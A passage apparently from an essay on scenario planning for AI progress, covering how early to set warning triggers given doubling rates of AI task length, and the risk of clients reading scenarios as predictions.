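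Planners can reduce the risk by setting the trigger early enough to leave time to prepare. Suppose preparations take two years and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months. That length will double four times during the preparations, so the trigger should be one-sixteenth of the length they consider dangerous. If it doubles every five months, the trigger should be about one twenty-eighth. Planners who are unsure of the rate should use the faster one and accept some false alarms.

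Even an early trigger may not be enough if AI progress suddenly speeds up. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. Preparations that take years and would be essential in that case have to start before the warning sign appears.

### Scenarios taken for predictions

People who receive a set of scenarios often want to know which one will happen. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, the futurist Hines describes a 1990s project for 18 large organisations on how science and technology might change the world by 2025. The clients understood the idea of a range of forecasts but still insisted on the team's "best shot". The resulting book had "Scenarios" in its title but rested on 83 assumptions that its writers called highly probable and 24 slightly less probable ones.

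The clients' request was reasonable, since a company can't develop a different product for every possible future. Without claiming to know what will happen, planners can name the future they consider most likely and show how the chosen plan would perform in the others. Publishing at least two incompatible scenarios makes it harder to mistake any one of them for a prediction, though a newspaper may still report only the most dramatic.
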